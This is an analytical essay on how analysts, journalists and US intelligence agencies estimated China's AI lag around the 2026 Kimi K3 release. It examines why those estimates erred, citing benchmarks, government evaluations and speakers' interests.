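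Before Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July, analysts did not expect a Chinese model as strong as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Days before the launch, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier".

Then Axios announced that America's commanding lead was gone. Its main evidence was that K3 had ranked first on Arena in front-end coding (building web pages). According to The Decoder, K3 scored 1,679 and Fable 5 scored 1,631. By Arena's formula, voters would prefer K3's page in about 57 of every 100 contests with a winner. But K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest mathematics problems in FrontierMath, while some American models solved close to 90%.

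Shares fell again, though much less than in 2025. According to thezvi, Google dropped 4.4% on the day, SpaceX 3.1% and Nvidia just over 2%. Google's fall may have had other causes, since Bloomberg had reported long delays to the company's next flagship model.

Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* reported that analysts now spoke of a gap of "a matter of weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", which the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce summarised in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But he told Chow that he didn't think "anybody truly knows what's going on".

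Moonshot itself had claimed less, conceding in its launch announcement that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. According to a commentary that OODA Loop summarised the next day, K3 was good but short of the frontier, and probably lacked dangerous hacking skills. Tests that UK AISI and CAISI published a week later mostly supported this assessment, although K3 completed one simulated attack on a weakly defended network.

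The estimate that K3 was "weeks" behind was right only on Artificial Analysis's index, where scaling01 put the gap at 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with more than four months on Epoch's. The earlier expectation that no Chinese model would equal Fable before 2027 underestimated progress in hacking. Moonshot's October model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well on AISI's simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, the model on which Anthropic based Fable 5. For general ability, the expectation may turn out about right, as scaling01's trend line projects that Chinese models will reach the level of Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview in March 2027.

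Earlier overestimates of China's lag made K3 look like a bigger leap. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described China as having gone, seemingly overnight, from up to five years behind to a few months behind. Chow similarly described the gap shrinking from years to months to weeks. Epoch's reconstruction shows no lag as long as two years since 2023, so most of that sudden progress came from correcting estimates that had overstated the lag.

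### What American intelligence agencies have said

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* (2025), an unclassified yearly summary of the agencies' views, used information available up to 18 March, two months after R1. According to Dawn, the agencies judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. "Almost certainly" refers to the existence of the strategy, not to its chance of success. The agencies also thought the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people online and support attacks on networks.

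The 2026 US Annual Threat Assessment came out on 18 March, when Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, presented it to the Senate. She said her briefing conveyed the intelligence agencies' assessment (Gabbard, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). The agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor (Defense One, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*, 2026). They also named AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as main components of national power (Kozlowskyj, *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, 2026).

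These statements describe China's aims and its rank among America's rivals. China would be the most capable competitor whether its models were one month behind or 12, so benchmarks can't confirm or refute that judgement. A more specific claim accompanied Chaillan's interview, that China was likely to dominate AI and several other technologies within about a decade, which would be around 2031. *Insurance Journal* attributed this claim to Western intelligence assessments.

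Reports to and by Congress have dealt mainly with matters other than the capabilities of Chinese AI. Schmidt told the Hoover Institution that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and he chaired, concluded in 2021 that America was not ready to win the coming competition. The House committees' report of November 2026 covered the Chinese military's purchases and the use of Chinese models by American companies.

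Of the official estimates, CAISI's are the easiest for outsiders to check, because CAISI names the model, the tests and the lag. Politicians' descriptions of its work have to be checked separately. After the joint tests of K3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that the report showed K3 was behind America's leading models. That was true of hacking, but the institutes had tested no other ability and had called their results preliminary.

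The agencies also hold classified estimates, which outsiders cannot check for accuracy. These may rest on much better evidence than the public estimates, such as intercepted messages or sources inside Chinese labs, but they may still be wrong. When an official refers to secret evidence, the public has a reason to ask for more information but cannot test the claim.

### Why the estimates went wrong

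Judging ability from inputs has caused more of these errors than any other habit, both overestimates and underestimates. Journalists put China ahead because of Wu Dao's parameter count. Schmidt used China's chip supply to put it years behind in May 2024 and ahead that November, but the supply can't have changed enough in six months to justify both. The China Leadership Monitor made a related criticism of an earlier report by Schmidt and the Harvard professor Graham Allison, arguing that a focus on research and development exaggerates China's challenge to American leadership.

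SemiAnalysis's remark about compute only partly fits this explanation. Its founder, Dylan Patel, conceded after K3 that a talented small team had made up for much of the shortage. He added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, which makes counting the chips inside China a poor way to estimate their compute. But K3 did not overtake the best American models, so the original claim that Chinese labs could not truly reach the frontier has held so far.

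Many people also read a trend into a single release. thezvi describes a cycle in which China looks one day further behind for every day without a new model, then seems to catch up all at once. He lists ten releases and events between R1 and K3 that could have set off another panic, and thinks none of them fundamentally changed the position. K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so extending that line in June would have predicted a model about that good.

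Projecting a trend doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on the tests used. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never on Epoch's. Those who made the two-to-three-year estimates had mostly paid too little attention to new models, rather than reading too much into one release.

Axios's main mistake with K3 was treating one test as a measure of overall capability, and Lutnick came close to making the same mistake in the opposite direction. CAISI's eight-month estimate is less open to that criticism because it combined nine benchmarks, but some readers mistakenly treated one Chinese model as representative of all Chinese AI.

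Early estimates were wrong partly because outsiders were slow to read Chinese work. When Ding and Xiao published their in-depth English study of China's large models, almost two years after Wu Dao 2.0 appeared, they knew of no earlier one. Schmidt was surprised by Qwen in late 2024, although Alibaba had been releasing Qwen models since 2023. But language was seldom the obstacle in later cases. A month before the market fell, DeepSeek had explained in English what its cost figure left out, and Moonshot acknowledged in K3's launch announcement that the model trailed two American ones.

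Evidence can also be out of date by the time it is published. The Chinese translation of *Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security, came out almost seven weeks after K3 but compared models from the winter. The report's forecast held up better, since it expected Chinese models to reach GPT-5's level in hacking during 2026 and GLM-5.2 had probably done so by June. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index. That was true in late October, but Fable 5.2 had since widened the gap to 18 points.

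The last suspect is self-interest. Almost everyone who made a prominent estimate had something to gain from it:

| Speaker | Interest | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolas Chaillan, 2021 | Founder of a security company selling to federal agencies | China had already won | Overestimated China's models |
| Eric Schmidt, May 2024 | Investor in American AI, including Anthropic | China two or three years behind | Underestimated China |
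| Eric Schmidt, November 2024 | The same | China ahead, or level | Overestimated China |
| Alexandr Wang, January 2025 | Ran a company selling data to American AI labs | DeepSeek had 50,000 secret H100s | Unproven |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | Sells V4 | V4 three to six months behind | Shorter than CAISI's eight months |
| Moonshot, July 2026 | Sells K3 | K3 behind two American models | Correct |
| Howard Lutnick, July 2026 | Heads the department that runs CAISI and controls chip exports | K3 behind the leading American models | Correct, but on hacking tests only |

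Chaillan's company, Prevent Breach, appears in a profile by Verdict. Alibaba owns the *South China Morning Post*, which published the articles by Chow and Shen about a gap of weeks, and Chow's article disclosed this ownership.

Knowing what policy someone wants does not show whether they will overestimate or underestimate Chinese AI, because they can argue for the same policy whether America is ahead or behind. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American companies in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In May 2024 Schmidt believed America was years ahead, and he also warned that regulating early could harm its position.

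It helps more to ask whether a claim goes against the speaker's interest. Moonshot's concession and DeepSeek's estimate for V4 were closer to the later test results than the headlines that followed K3 and R1. But the Chinese researchers interviewed for *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 were also playing down their own country's work, and their estimate was at least ten months too long.
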